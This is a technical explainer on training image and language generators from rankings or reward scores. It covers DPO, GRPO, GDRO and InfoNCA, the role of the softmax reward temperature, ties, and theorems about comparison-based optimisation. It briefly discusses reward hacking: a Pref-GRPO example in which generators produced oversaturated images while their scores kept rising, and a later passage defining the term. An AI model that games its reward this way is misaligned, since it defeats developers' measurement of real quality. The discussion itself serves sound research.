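# Training generative models on rankings alone or on reward scores, and the role of the softmax temperature

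## Scores, rankings and how a model learns from them

A generative model produces an output, such as text or an image, in answer to a prompt. Its first and longest round of training fits it to a large body of existing material. Developers then usually train it again on judgements of its own outputs, so that it favours the ones people want. A judge can give each output a numerical score or rank several outputs from best to worst. Scores contain more information than rankings. For example, scores of 9, 8 and 2 give the order of three outputs and also show that the last is far behind the other two, which a ranking would not show. Whether this extra information makes a better model is disputed.

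Developers of image generators have answered this question in opposite ways. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) built two automatic judges, one from pairs of images that people had labelled better and worse, and the other from absolute scores on a five-point scale. They kept the judge built from scores because the generator trained against it made images with finer texture and fewer flaws. They explain this by saying that a score records how good an image is, while a pair records only which of two is better. The evidence is fairly weak, because they illustrate the difference with images for three prompts, and the people who gave scores and those who compared pairs followed different instructions. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced scores with the results of comparisons, because generators trained on scores had come to produce oversaturated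 or unnaturally dark pictures while the scores kept rising.

### The objective and its solution

Researchers treat the model as a *policy*, a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A *reward score* is a number given to one output. It may come directly from a person, from a learned reward model (a second neural network fitted to human judgements), or from a checker, such as a program that reads the lettering in a picture and counts the correct characters. Many methods sample a *group* of K outputs for the same prompt and compare them.

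Most methods start from the same objective:

expected reward − β × drift from the reference policy

The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for an output to the reference policy's. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on outputs like those it was fitted to, and a policy free to drift may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

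The objective has an exact solution. Write π for the policy, π₀ for the reference policy and r(y) for the score of output y. The best policy is then

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β and rearranging turns it into the KL divergence between the policy and the distribution on the right-hand side, minus log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical.

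Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference policy gives the dull one with probability 0.8 and the good one with probability 0.2, and their scores are 1 and 2. With β at 1, the best policy gives the good answer 40% of the time. This rises to 65% with β at 0.5, and to above 99.9% with β at 0.1, the value Rafailov and colleagues used in most of their runs. If β stays at 1 but the good answer's score drops from 2 to 1.5, the ranking is unchanged, but the good answer's share falls from 40% to 29%.

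So the solution depends on the gaps between scores, and their order alone does not determine it. The scores' absolute level and overall scale are dispensable, though. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same number to every score for a prompt does not change the solution, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, which engineers tune anyway. But an order also loses the relative spacing of the scores, such as whether the second-best output in a group is close to the best or the worst, and no choice of β can restore it.

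### From hidden scores to choices

Comparisons can still carry information about gaps, provided the judges are not perfectly consistent. The standard account of how is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden score and that a judge prefers output A to output B with probability

exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The chance that the judge picks A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when A's score is 1 higher, and about 95% when it is 3 higher. A single comparison shows little more than which output is probably better, but a hundred comparisons of the same two outputs give a fair estimate of the difference in score.

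The Plackett-Luce model extends this to whole rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks a winner from all K outputs, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks in the same way from those that remain until all are ranked. For three outputs with hidden scores 2, 1 and 0, the chance of the correct ranking is 0.67 for the first pick times 0.73 for the second, or about 49%. With two outputs, the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, notes that rankings give more information than pairs but take annotators more work, and that developers can also break a ranking into pairs.

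OpenAI did the latter for its InstructGPT language models. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI then fitted a reward model whose score differences represent the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to another. The labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They disagreed often enough for a Bradley-Terry model to infer the gaps between scores, although some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste, which the model does not distinguish from noise.

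### Learning from pairs and from groups

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on pairs and requires no separate reward model. Rearranging the solution above gives the score in terms of the best policy: r(y) equals β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a term containing Z. Z is impractical to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two scores, and Z cancels from that difference because it is the same for every output to one prompt. The remaining quantity, β × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), is the *implicit reward* s. The DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(s(better) − s(worse)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. Each update raises the implicit reward of the better output relative to that of the worse one, and the update is stronger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly.

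*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which learns from the scores of a group of answers to the same question. The policy produced 64 answers to each mathematics question. An answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to the advantage, while a KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts.

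GRPO's division step removes the overall size of the gaps between scores and keeps only their relative spacing, so scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.73 produce exactly the same four advantages as scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. *Pref-GRPO* attributes the spoiled pictures to this step. Reward models often give near-identical scores to similar images, and the division turns these trivial differences into large advantages. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related bias towards questions on which the answers barely differ in correctness. Some later methods leave the division out. Ranks also discard the absolute size of the gaps, so comparing them with GRPO with the division only tests even spacing against measured relative spacing.

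Both DPO and GRPO require the probability that the policy assigns to an output. For a language model, this is exactly the product of the probabilities of the output's successive tokens. Diffusion and flow models make an image by removing noise step by step, and the probability of that image is intractable. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that DPO-type methods therefore measure how much lower the model's error is than the reference policy's when predicting the noise mixed into an image.

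### Three situations under one name

The phrase "learning from rankings" covers three situations, which differ in what has happened to the gaps.

When judges only compare answers, the data doesn't record how much better one answer is than another, so developers have to decide before collecting it whether to ask for scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that they should, because order-only human feedback has fundamental limits. It reports that models trained with cardinal feedback, which expresses the size of the difference between answers, were more preferable and did better on preference benchmarks. A middle option is to ask annotators whether the winner is slightly or significantly better.

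Some methods have scores but deliberately use only their order. The clearest example is *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a variant of GRPO for language models. A reward model scores each response in a group, and the method then replaces the scores with evenly spaced advantages, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. The paper argues that reward models learn from comparisons and so are more reliable about which response is better than about the margin. Similarly, in an early test of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and kept only the six resulting pairs for each opening. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a common practice that discards responses as well as score gaps, by pairing the best-scoring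 response with a random other and dropping the rest. A gain from restoring the scores could therefore also come from restoring the dropped responses. For image generators, *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a softmax to the scores, with a reward temperature τ that shifts training between using their order and using the gaps between them.

In the remaining situation, developers rebuild scores from many noisy comparisons. The InstructGPT reward model is one example, and the win rates in *Pref-GRPO* seem to be another. There, an automatic judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the judge never contradicts itself, four images will receive win rates of 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 however much they really differ, which gives only their ranks. The win rates can reflect the size of the differences only if repeated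 judgements disagree.

A single project can use all three. People compare responses, a reward model turns the comparisons into scores, and a method like GOPO turns the scores back into ranks.

Whether to train on rankings alone or on scores may depend on where the scores come from. The gaps between an exact checker's scores are real, so training on rankings alone, which uses the order of the outputs but not the size of the gaps, discards accurate information. The gaps between a learned reward model's scores may be mostly error, in which case discarding them could help. For human judges, the answer depends on whether people can reliably state how much better one output is than another. Experiments that compare loss functions can't settle that, because it is a question about people.

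### What "as well as" could mean

Whether a model trained on rankings alone does as well as one trained on scores also depends on how success is measured, and the literature uses at least four measures.

Final quality is the obvious thing to compare, but measuring it requires a judge other than the score used in training. *GOPO* (Choi and colleagues) reports both reward curves and win rates judged by a separate language model, and the win rates are more informative.

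Training speed can be measured in steps, as in *GOPO*, or in computing time. *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Choi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures computing time. Its method took 90 hours of processor time to raise an image generator's score from 0.24 to 0.95 on GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the requested objects.

One known stability problem in DPO is that it constrains only the difference between two implicit rewards, so the probability of the better output can fall throughout training as long as that of the worse output falls faster. Chen and colleagues find that their score-based extension of DPO has the same problem, so using scores does not fix it.

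The last measure is resistance to *reward hacking*, in which the score rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. This resistance can conflict with speed, because a method that raises the score quickly may also start exploiting the score's flaws quickly, and a plot of the training score alone doesn't distinguish real improvement from reward hacking.

On any of these measures, a fair test has to change only the signal, which is hard to do for images. Choi, Zhu and colleagues found that the way a method estimates an image's probability affected the results far more than the choice of loss. If two image methods differ in both, a better result from one is weak evidence about ranks versus scores.

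## What the temperature does to the training signal

GDRO, the image method of Wang and colleagues, and InfoNCA, the extension of DPO by Chen and colleagues, handle scores in almost the same way. Both convert the scores of a group into shares that add up to one, and then train the model towards those shares. Output i receives the share

qᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where rᵢ is its score and the sum covers all K outputs in the group. The formula is a softmax, the shares together form the *target distribution* q, and τ is the *reward temperature*. It is unrelated to the temperature that users set when they sample text from a language model.

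In this formula, the ratio of two outputs' shares depends only on the gap between their scores relative to τ. An output that scores τ higher than another gets about 2.7 times its share. If the gap is ten times τ, the ratio is about 22,000. If it is a tenth of τ, the ratio is 1.1, so the shares are nearly equal. The table shows the effect on a group of four outputs with scores of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

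| τ | Target shares | Effective number of outputs | First push on each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41, 0.33, 0.18, 0.08 | 3.2 | +0.15, +0.08, −0.07, −0.17 |
| 0.05 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.3 | +0.63, −0.13, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 0.025 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 | +0.73, −0.23, −0.25, −0.25 |

The effective number of outputs is 1/Σq². It equals 4 when four outputs have equal shares and 1 when a single output has the entire share. At a τ of 0.05, the value in GDRO's main experiments, the target for this group gives nearly the entire share to the highest-scoring output.

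Under the Plackett-Luce model, the target qᵢ is also the chance that a judge like those in the previous section, with hidden scores r/τ, picks output i first. Such a judge prefers the output scoring 1.0 to the one scoring 0.9 in 55% of comparisons at a τ of 0.5, and in 88% at 0.05. Using a positive temperature therefore amounts to treating exact scores as if a noisy judge had produced them, and the noise disappears as τ falls to zero.

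Chen and colleagues derive the same formula from a guessing game. One of K shuffled responses is from the ideal policy, and the rest are from the reference policy. Given only the scores, the probability that response i came from the ideal policy is qᵢ. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the ideal policy is exp(r/τ) times as likely as the reference policy to produce a response with score r, up to a constant that is the same for all K responses.

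### The loss and its gradient

The model's implicit rewards define a second distribution over the same group:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. Since log pᵢ is sᵢ minus the logarithm of the denominator, and the target shares add up to one, the loss simplifies to

log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − Σᵢ qᵢ sᵢ

The derivative of the first term with respect to sᵢ is pᵢ and the derivative of the second is −qᵢ, so the gradient is pᵢ − qᵢ. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so each update raises sᵢ if the output's share pᵢ is below its target qᵢ and lowers sᵢ if it is above.

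At the start the policy is identical to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and each of the four outputs has a share of 0.25. Subtracting 0.25 from the target shares gives the first pushes in the table. At a τ of 0.5 training raises the second-best output, which scored 0.9, but below a τ of about 0.09 training lowers it at first, even though it is nearly as good as the best one. The outputs that scored 0.6 and 0.2 receive almost identical pushes at the two lower temperatures, so the large gap between their scores has almost no effect on the first update.

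At high temperatures the exponentials are nearly linear, so the first push is close to (rᵢ − the group's mean score)/(Kτ). This has the form of GRPO's advantage, and in *Listwise Policy Optimization*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore interpret GRPO's division by the standard deviation as a choice of temperature. The first update also preserves the relative spacing of the scores best at a high τ. Lowering τ exaggerates the gaps near the top of the group and flattens those lower down.

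Qu and colleagues list some useful properties that this gradient shares with their own method for language models. Each output's gradient is at most 1 in size, the gradients in a group sum to zero, and they shrink as the model approaches the target. A policy-gradient method keeps applying the same advantages for as long as it reuses a group, and relies on other mechanisms, such as clipping, to stop the updates in time. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, proves for a closely related loss that the gradient vanishes only when the model's distribution matches the target.

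A loss of this kind penalises overshooting. ListNet used one for search in 2007, applying one softmax to the relevance labels of a list of documents and another to the predicted scores, as *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) recounts. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) treats the penalty as a defect. For two documents rated 2 and 1, predicted scores of 20 and 1 give the right order but a loss of about 5.1, while scores of 1 and 2 give the wrong order but a loss of only about 1.0. The penalty doesn't help a search engine, which only needs the order. It's more reasonable for a generative model, because the size of a gap in s determines how much probability moves from one output to another.

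### Slow training and stopping short

Two softmaxes produce the same shares only when their inputs differ by a constant. The push therefore stops when sᵢ = rᵢ/τ + C, where C is the same for every output to a prompt. The implicit reward is β × log(π/π₀), and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/(βτ)) / Z

This is the solution of the KL-penalised objective from the previous section, with βτ in place of β. In the earlier example of a dull answer and a good one, setting β to 1 and τ to 0.5 gives the good answer 65% of the time, the same as setting β to 0.5 without a temperature.

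Chen and colleagues prove this result for a model with unlimited capacity and data. Their theorem sets β, the coefficient in the implicit reward, to 1, so the solution contains only τ. The product appears in their code, which divides the scores by τ and multiplies the log-ratio by β. For image models, s comes from prediction errors and β absorbs the number of denoising steps, which is why GDRO's values for β (12 for rendering text and 6 for arranging objects) look so large next to InfoNCA's default of 0.01.

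(The text of the GDRO paper divides s by τ as well at one point, but the loss itself does not. If it did, τ would cancel out of the optimum and β alone would determine how far the model moves.)

A high temperature can slow learning and limit how far the model eventually moves toward the best outputs. At a τ of 0.5, the initial training signal for the best of the four outputs is about a quarter as strong as at 0.05, though more updates or a higher learning rate can make up for this. The final implicit rewards of the best and worst outputs are also only 1.6 apart at a τ of 0.5, compared with 16 at 0.05. If β is 1, training raises the probability of the best output relative to the worst by a factor of 5 in the first case and nearly 9 million in the second. Lowering βτ is the only way to close that difference, however long the model trains.

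β and τ affect training speed differently. A given gradient with respect to s changes the log-probability of an output in proportion to β. At high temperatures, the first update to the log-probabilities therefore scales with β/τ, while the optimum depends on βτ. Raising τ or lowering β slows training, but raising τ brings the optimum closer to the reference policy, while lowering β moves it further away. Two runs with the same βτ have the same optimum but can take quite different paths to it, so their policies may differ after a fixed number of updates. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each gradient by its recent size, remove part of the difference in speed.

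This makes temperature experiments harder to interpret. If a run with a high τ ends with a low score, it may still have been improving towards a good policy, or it may have already converged to one that stays too close to the reference model. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result at their highest temperature to the smaller differences between the targets, which would cause both problems. Training until the curve flattens would separate the two explanations, as would comparing runs with the same βτ.

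Training stops short of the highest-scoring outputs partly because the reference policy is frozen. In the methods of Qu and colleagues and of Kaddour, each round of training starts from fresh outputs and uses the latest policy as the reference. Qu and colleagues show that, in the idealised case where every round reaches its target, t rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(t × r/τ). Ten rounds at a τ of 0.5 then give the same result as one round at 0.05. Continued training therefore converges on the highest-scoring outputs at any temperature, and a high τ only slows it down. InfoNCA and GDRO keep the reference fixed, so for them τ also determines where training ends.

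### What remains as the temperature falls to zero

As τ approaches zero, the best output's share approaches 1 and every other share approaches 0. The loss becomes −log p for the best output, so the order of the other outputs has no effect. In the example, the other three all receive a first push of −0.25, and swapping the second and fourth would not change the loss.

GDRO's full loss avoids this by working in stages, like a Plackett-Luce judge. The first stage compares all K outputs, as above. The next removes the best one and applies the softmax to the scores of those that remain, then compares this new target with the model's distribution over the same outputs. This continues until two outputs are left. With the outputs sorted from best to worst, the loss is

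Σᵢ [ log Σ exp(sₘ) − Σ qᵢ(j) sⱼ ]

where i runs from 1 to K − 1, the inner sums cover only outputs i to K, and qᵢ(j) is the share of output j at stage i. As τ approaches zero, each stage's target puts everything on the best remaining output. The second inner sum shrinks to sᵢ, and the loss becomes the negative logarithm of the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking. Search engine researchers know this limit as ListMLE, which dates from 2008.

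GDRO's stages are a compromise between using only the winner and comparing every possible ordering. Full ListNet compares two probability distributions over all orderings, as *Modeling Label Ambiguity for Neural List-Wise Learning to Rank* (2017) explains. Ten documents have 3.6 million orderings, so ListNet's inventors limited the comparison to the top places, usually only the first. GDRO needs only K − 1 softmaxes because it uses a single ordering, from the best output to the worst.

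With positive τ, the condition s = r/τ + C satisfies every stage at once, so the staged loss has the same optimum as the simpler one. Its first pushes are different, though:

| τ | Score 1.0 | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.15 | +0.31 | +0.09 | −0.55 |
| 0.05 | +0.63 | +0.53 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| 0.025 | +0.73 | +0.43 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| Ranking only | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

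The runner-up now always rises because it wins the second stage. At τ = 0.5, its first push is stronger than that of the best output, which takes part in only one stage. The worst output gets the strongest push, downward, because it appears in every stage and never wins.

Any four scores in strict order give the pushes in the bottom row. The row for 0.05 differs mainly in how it divides the upward push between the top two outputs, so for this group GDRO's usual temperature begins training much as a ranking would. Closer scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84 at the same temperature give first pushes of +0.16, +0.17, +0.02 and −0.35, far weaker than those of the ranking. How much a comparison of τ = 0.05 with τ = 0 can show about the value of scores therefore depends on how often the outputs in a group score within about 0.1 of each other.

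When K is 2, there is only one stage, and the two losses are the same. If Δ is the implicit reward of the better output minus that of the worse one, the zero-temperature limit is log(1 + exp(−Δ)), which equals −log σ(Δ), the DPO loss. At a positive temperature, the label is soft. For example, outputs scoring 1.0 and 0.9 at a τ of 0.05 give a target of 88% to 12%, and the loss is minimized when Δ is 2.

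### Why a ranking has no stopping point

The DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows and approaches zero only as Δ goes to infinity. It is 0.127 when Δ is 2, 0.0067 when Δ is 5 and 0.000045 when Δ is 10. Similarly, once the implicit rewards are in the order of a strict ranking, multiplying them all by a number greater than one lowers the Plackett-Luce loss. Δ grows more slowly as training continues, however. If training could adjust the implicit rewards of a pair directly, Δ would grow with the logarithm of the number of updates, so ten times as many updates would add about 2.3.

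*Modelling rankings in R* (2018), which describes a software package for the Plackett-Luce model, notes that, in general, the estimated scores are finite if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. A single strict ranking cannot satisfy this condition, because the last item has not beaten anything. The package can add artificial rankings that complete these chains. A positive τ has a comparable effect, since it gives even the worst output a small share of the target, as if it had won a few comparisons.

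The condition matters most when the ranking comes from scores, because a checker that scores a fixed set of outputs always gives the same order. Converting its scores to ranks removes the gaps between them, and training can't recover those gaps from disagreement between rankings because there is none.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if judges always prefer one output to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in score. The best policy then never produces the losing output, whatever the weight β on the KL penalty. They point out that this can easily happen by accident in small samples. A single comparison is always unanimous, and if judges prefer the better output 80% of the time, three independent comparisons will be unanimous about half the time.

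*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem for whole datasets in which each output occurs in only one pair. A sufficiently flexible model can then send every gap to infinity, and β "can limit the speed" at which the gaps grow but doesn't keep them finite. This setting is close to ordinary practice, because most datasets contain only one or a few judgements per pair while the models have billions of parameters. A less flexible model might be unable to order all of its training pairs correctly at once, and the conflicts between pairs would then keep the gaps finite.

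The gap can widen even while the winner becomes less likely. An output's probability cannot exceed 1, so the winner's implicit reward has a ceiling, and the gap can widen indefinitely only if the loser's probability falls towards zero. The probability removed from the loser can move to any other output. Fisch and colleagues prove that, in a toy language model that ignores word order, DPO moves probability away from both texts and towards one that just repeats whichever word most distinguishes the winner from the loser. The winner's probability falls most when the two texts are similar.

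Image models have the same asymmetry. Their implicit reward depends on the prediction error, which cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit. Once the model predicts the best image about as well as it can, it can widen the gaps further only by predicting the other images worse. Wang and colleagues saw the likelihood of even the best image fall during training, though more slowly than that of the worst. They added a loss term that penalises the prediction error on the best image. This protects the best image but doesn't limit the gaps, because the errors on the other images can still grow.

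Training on a ranking therefore needs some other limit. The simplest is to stop early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as standard practice. Fisch and colleagues warn that stopping early enough to protect pairs of similar texts may leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more. The result of a run at a τ of zero therefore depends on the number of updates and the learning rate in a way that, in principle, the result at a positive τ does not. At a τ of 0.025, the optimum for the example group is finite but puts the best and worst outputs 32 apart in s, a gap that a normal training run might never reach.

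Another option is to give the gap a finite target. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the logistic loss with a squared one that pulls the gap in log-ratios towards a fixed value, which is smaller when the KL coefficient is larger. Fisch and colleagues fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in that model's scores. They also propose adding a KL penalty, averaged over the reference policy's outputs, to the DPO loss. This penalty goes to infinity as the policy's probability of an output that the reference policy produces approaches zero, while the DPO loss can barely decrease further, so the optimum is finite.

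The version with a reward model amounts to training on scores again. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains why the older method of fitting a reward model and then applying reinforcement learning seems to suffer less from this problem. A reward model trained with ordinary precautions never reaches the infinite scores that unanimous comparisons would require, and its moderate scores keep the policy near the reference.

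The InfoNCA optimum fixes the gaps between implicit rewards but leaves the constant C arbitrary, so all the implicit rewards can fall together during training. The companion method, NCA, scores each response separately. One term raises the response's implicit reward in proportion to qᵢ, and another lowers it with a weight of 1/K. The first update has the same direction as in InfoNCA, but the balance of the two terms also fixes the level of the implicit rewards. In the limit as τ goes to zero, the best response's implicit reward settles at log K, about 1.4 for a group of four, and only the other responses' rewards keep falling.

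### Ties and near-ties

Proofs about the limit usually assume that no two scores are equal. Chen and colleagues state this assumption when they derive DPO, and Wang and colleagues make it tacitly in the corresponding proof by giving the whole target to a single output at each stage. But ties are common in practice. A checker that only marks answers right or wrong must give at least two outputs the same score whenever a group has more than two.

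Tied outputs have equal shares at every positive temperature, so their shares stay equal as the temperature approaches zero. In that limit, scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give a target of ½, ½, 0 and 0. The loss then pulls the implicit rewards of the two correct answers together until they are equal, while it keeps widening the gap between correct and incorrect answers without limit. If all four answers are correct, the target is uniform and the first gradient is zero.

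A strict ranking cannot express any of this. Someone has to put one of the two correct answers first, perhaps by their order in a file, and the Plackett-Luce loss then pushes them apart without limit. It also separates the two wrong answers, giving them initial pushes of −0.08 and −1.08 although they are equally wrong. Breaking ties at random each time the group comes up removes the problem on average, because the contradictory orders cancel out. *A scale invariant ranking function for learning-to-rank* (2021) describes another solution, an implementation of ListMLE that omits the loss between tied items, so that nothing pushes them apart or holds them together.

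GDRO's staged loss also has a small irregularity when two winners tie, even with its soft targets. It removes one after the first stage, and the other wins the second. The sort order alone determines which of them gets a first push of +0.25 and which gets +0.92. The optimum still gives them equal implicit rewards.

Near-ties probably matter more than exact ties when the scores come from a learned model. At a τ of 0.05, two images with scores of 0.71 and 0.70 have shares in the ratio 1.2 to 1, so the target hardly changes if a small scoring error has reversed their true order. In a ranking, the same error swaps the two images completely. Errors in the size of a gap don't affect a ranking, but errors in its sign affect it strongly, and those are most likely where the gap is small. A softmax with a suitable temperature is instead sensitive to large errors in size, since an output whose score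 is far too high can take almost the entire target.

### The units of the score

The effect of a temperature depends on the scale of the scores, because only r/τ enters the formula. If a checker reports percentages instead of fractions, τ has to rise from 0.05 to 5 to produce the same target. Kaddour illustrates this with scores of 1, 0 and −1 and scores of 100, 0 and −100, which have the same order and relative spacing. At a τ of 1, the best output's share is 67% with the first set and practically 100% with the second.

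Published temperatures are therefore hard to compare. InfoNCA's default τ is 0.01, and its data are rated from 0 to 10. If the ratings enter the loss unscaled, a response rated half a point higher than another gets exp(50) times its share of the target, which leaves only the best response and its exact ties. Even if the ratings were first divided by ten, the factor would be about 150, so a method with access to scores can still use little more than the identity of the best response.

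One remedy is to choose the temperature indirectly. The target distribution maximizes the average score minus τ times the divergence from the starting shares. *V-MPO* (2019), a reinforcement learning method for control tasks, sets a limit on this divergence and adjusts the temperature during training to meet it. For the example group, a limit of 0.14 would give a τ of about 0.5. If the scores were a hundred times larger, the same limit would give a τ of about 50 and the same target.

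Kaddour instead standardises the scores within each group, as GRPO does, and finds that the temperature then needs little tuning. The drawback, as with GRPO, is that this discards the absolute size of the gaps between scores. Without standardising, a fixed τ of 0.05 gives the best of four outputs with evenly spaced scores a share of 33% if the scores are 0.01 apart and 98% if they are 0.2 apart, whereas standardising gives both groups the same target.

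## Proofs about what rankings can and cannot reveal

A model trained on rankings may perform badly only because of the loss its developers chose. Proofs about what rankings can reveal apply to every loss, because they cover any method that learns from rankings alone. Broadly, rankings are enough to pick the best output for one prompt and to guide a search towards better solutions, but they are not enough when a model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others, because the right choice then depends on the sizes of the gains and losses.

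### What an order is enough for

The best of K outputs is the one ranked highest. Squaring positive scores, taking their logarithms or applying any other strictly increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged, so a checker with a badly distorted scale picks the same output as a perfect one, provided it gets the order right. A model that could treat every prompt separately, with no penalty for drifting from the reference policy, could learn the best available answer to each prompt from rankings alone.

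Training makes small changes to a model's parameters, though, so comparisons also have to show which changes are improvements. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, prove that they can. Their method minimises a function f of d parameters without ever seeing its value. At each step it perturbs the current parameters in m random directions, and a judge returns the best k of the resulting points in order. A ranking of the best three out of five, for example, gives the order of nine of the ten pairs. For each ordered pair, the method subtracts the better point from the worse one. A single comparison is a crude signal, but the average of these differences over random directions points roughly towards higher f, so the method steps the opposite way.

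The theorem assumes that f is twice differentiable and bounded below, and that its slope changes at a bounded rate. It does not require f to be convex. After T steps, the smallest gradient is, in expectation, at most of order √(d/T), so halving it takes four times as many steps. The guarantee covers only the gradient, which can also be near zero at a poor local optimum, and it assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Tang and colleagues also note that smaller perturbations give a more accurate direction but produce points that people can hardly tell apart. In their demonstration, people ranked pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the method adjusted the latent input behind a picture rather than the generator's weights.

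For smooth convex functions, which have no poor local optima, an optimizer loses little efficiency by using only comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, measure the required accuracy by A = LR²/ε, where L bounds the curvature, R is the distance from the starting point to a minimum and ε is the error allowed. Methods that use exact values need on the order of d√A evaluations, where d is the number of parameters. Richtárik and Mahran's method needs the same number of comparisons up to logarithmic factors. With a thousand parameters and an A of 10,000, the main logarithm is about 17. For A between 32 and d², no comparison method can do much better, because two exact values determine a comparison, and a much faster comparison method would therefore break a known lower bound for methods that use exact values.

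Comparisons reveal the direction of the slope but not its steepness, because multiplying f by ten makes the gradient ten times larger and changes no comparison. The usual fast methods need the steepness to scale their steps. Richtárik and Mahran instead use only the direction, and choose how far to move by comparing points along a line and then within a plane. Their result still holds if the judge makes some errors, as long as each answer is right with at least a known probability above one half.

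A Bradley-Terry judge doesn't meet that condition, because the chance of a correct answer falls towards one half as two points get closer. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* (Wang, Wang and Johansson, 2025) lets the judge compare two noisy evaluations, and its bound on the average gradient contains noise terms that do not shrink with more steps. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) proves that with a Bradley-Terry judge the number of comparisons must grow with the square of the number of parameters, even for some smooth convex functions, whereas linear growth is enough with noisy values. Quadratic growth would be prohibitive for a model with billions of parameters, but DPO and GRPO do not search by trial and error, because they compute exactly how each parameter affects the probability of an output.

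All of these theorems assume that the judge compares two settings of the parameters by the value of f. For a generative model, f would be something like the average quality over all prompts, so the judge would have to compare two whole models. In ordinary preference data, the judge compares two outputs for the same prompt, so the data don't show how a gain on one prompt compares with a loss on another.

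### Ranks as quantiles

A rank becomes more informative as the group grows. If an output is better than 80% of what the policy would produce for a prompt, the share of the other outputs in its group that it beats estimates that 80% with a standard error of 0.23 in a group of four and 0.05 in a group of 64. In a very large group, its rank is effectively its quantile.

*Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) proves the corresponding result for training. The methods it covers draw samples from a distribution, rank them by score, and weight each by its rank. As the number of samples goes to infinity, the update converges with probability one to an update whose weights depend on quantiles. The proof doesn't give a sample size at which the approximation becomes good, but according to the paper it is presumably larger than the sizes in common use. The theorem applies to methods that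 have scores but use only their order. In GOPO, for example, Choi and colleagues use evenly spaced advantages. For a large group, a response's advantage is approximately four times the fraction of the policy's outputs that it beats, minus two.

So training on ranks has a definite objective, but it is not the average score. The paper proves that if the top half of the samples get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, the median score never falls along an idealised, continuous training path. The average still can. Suppose 90% of a policy's outputs score 0.6 and the rest score 0.5. If the 90% improve to 0.65 and the rest drop to zero, the median rises but the average falls from 0.59 to 0.585. The paper still argues for quantiles, partly because a few extreme values can dominate an average, which is a reasonable concern when a learned reward model supplies the scores.

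A quantile measures how rare it is for the policy to do this well on a prompt, but not whether doing well matters. Using quantiles, like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, gives a prompt with trivial score differences as much influence on training as one with large differences.

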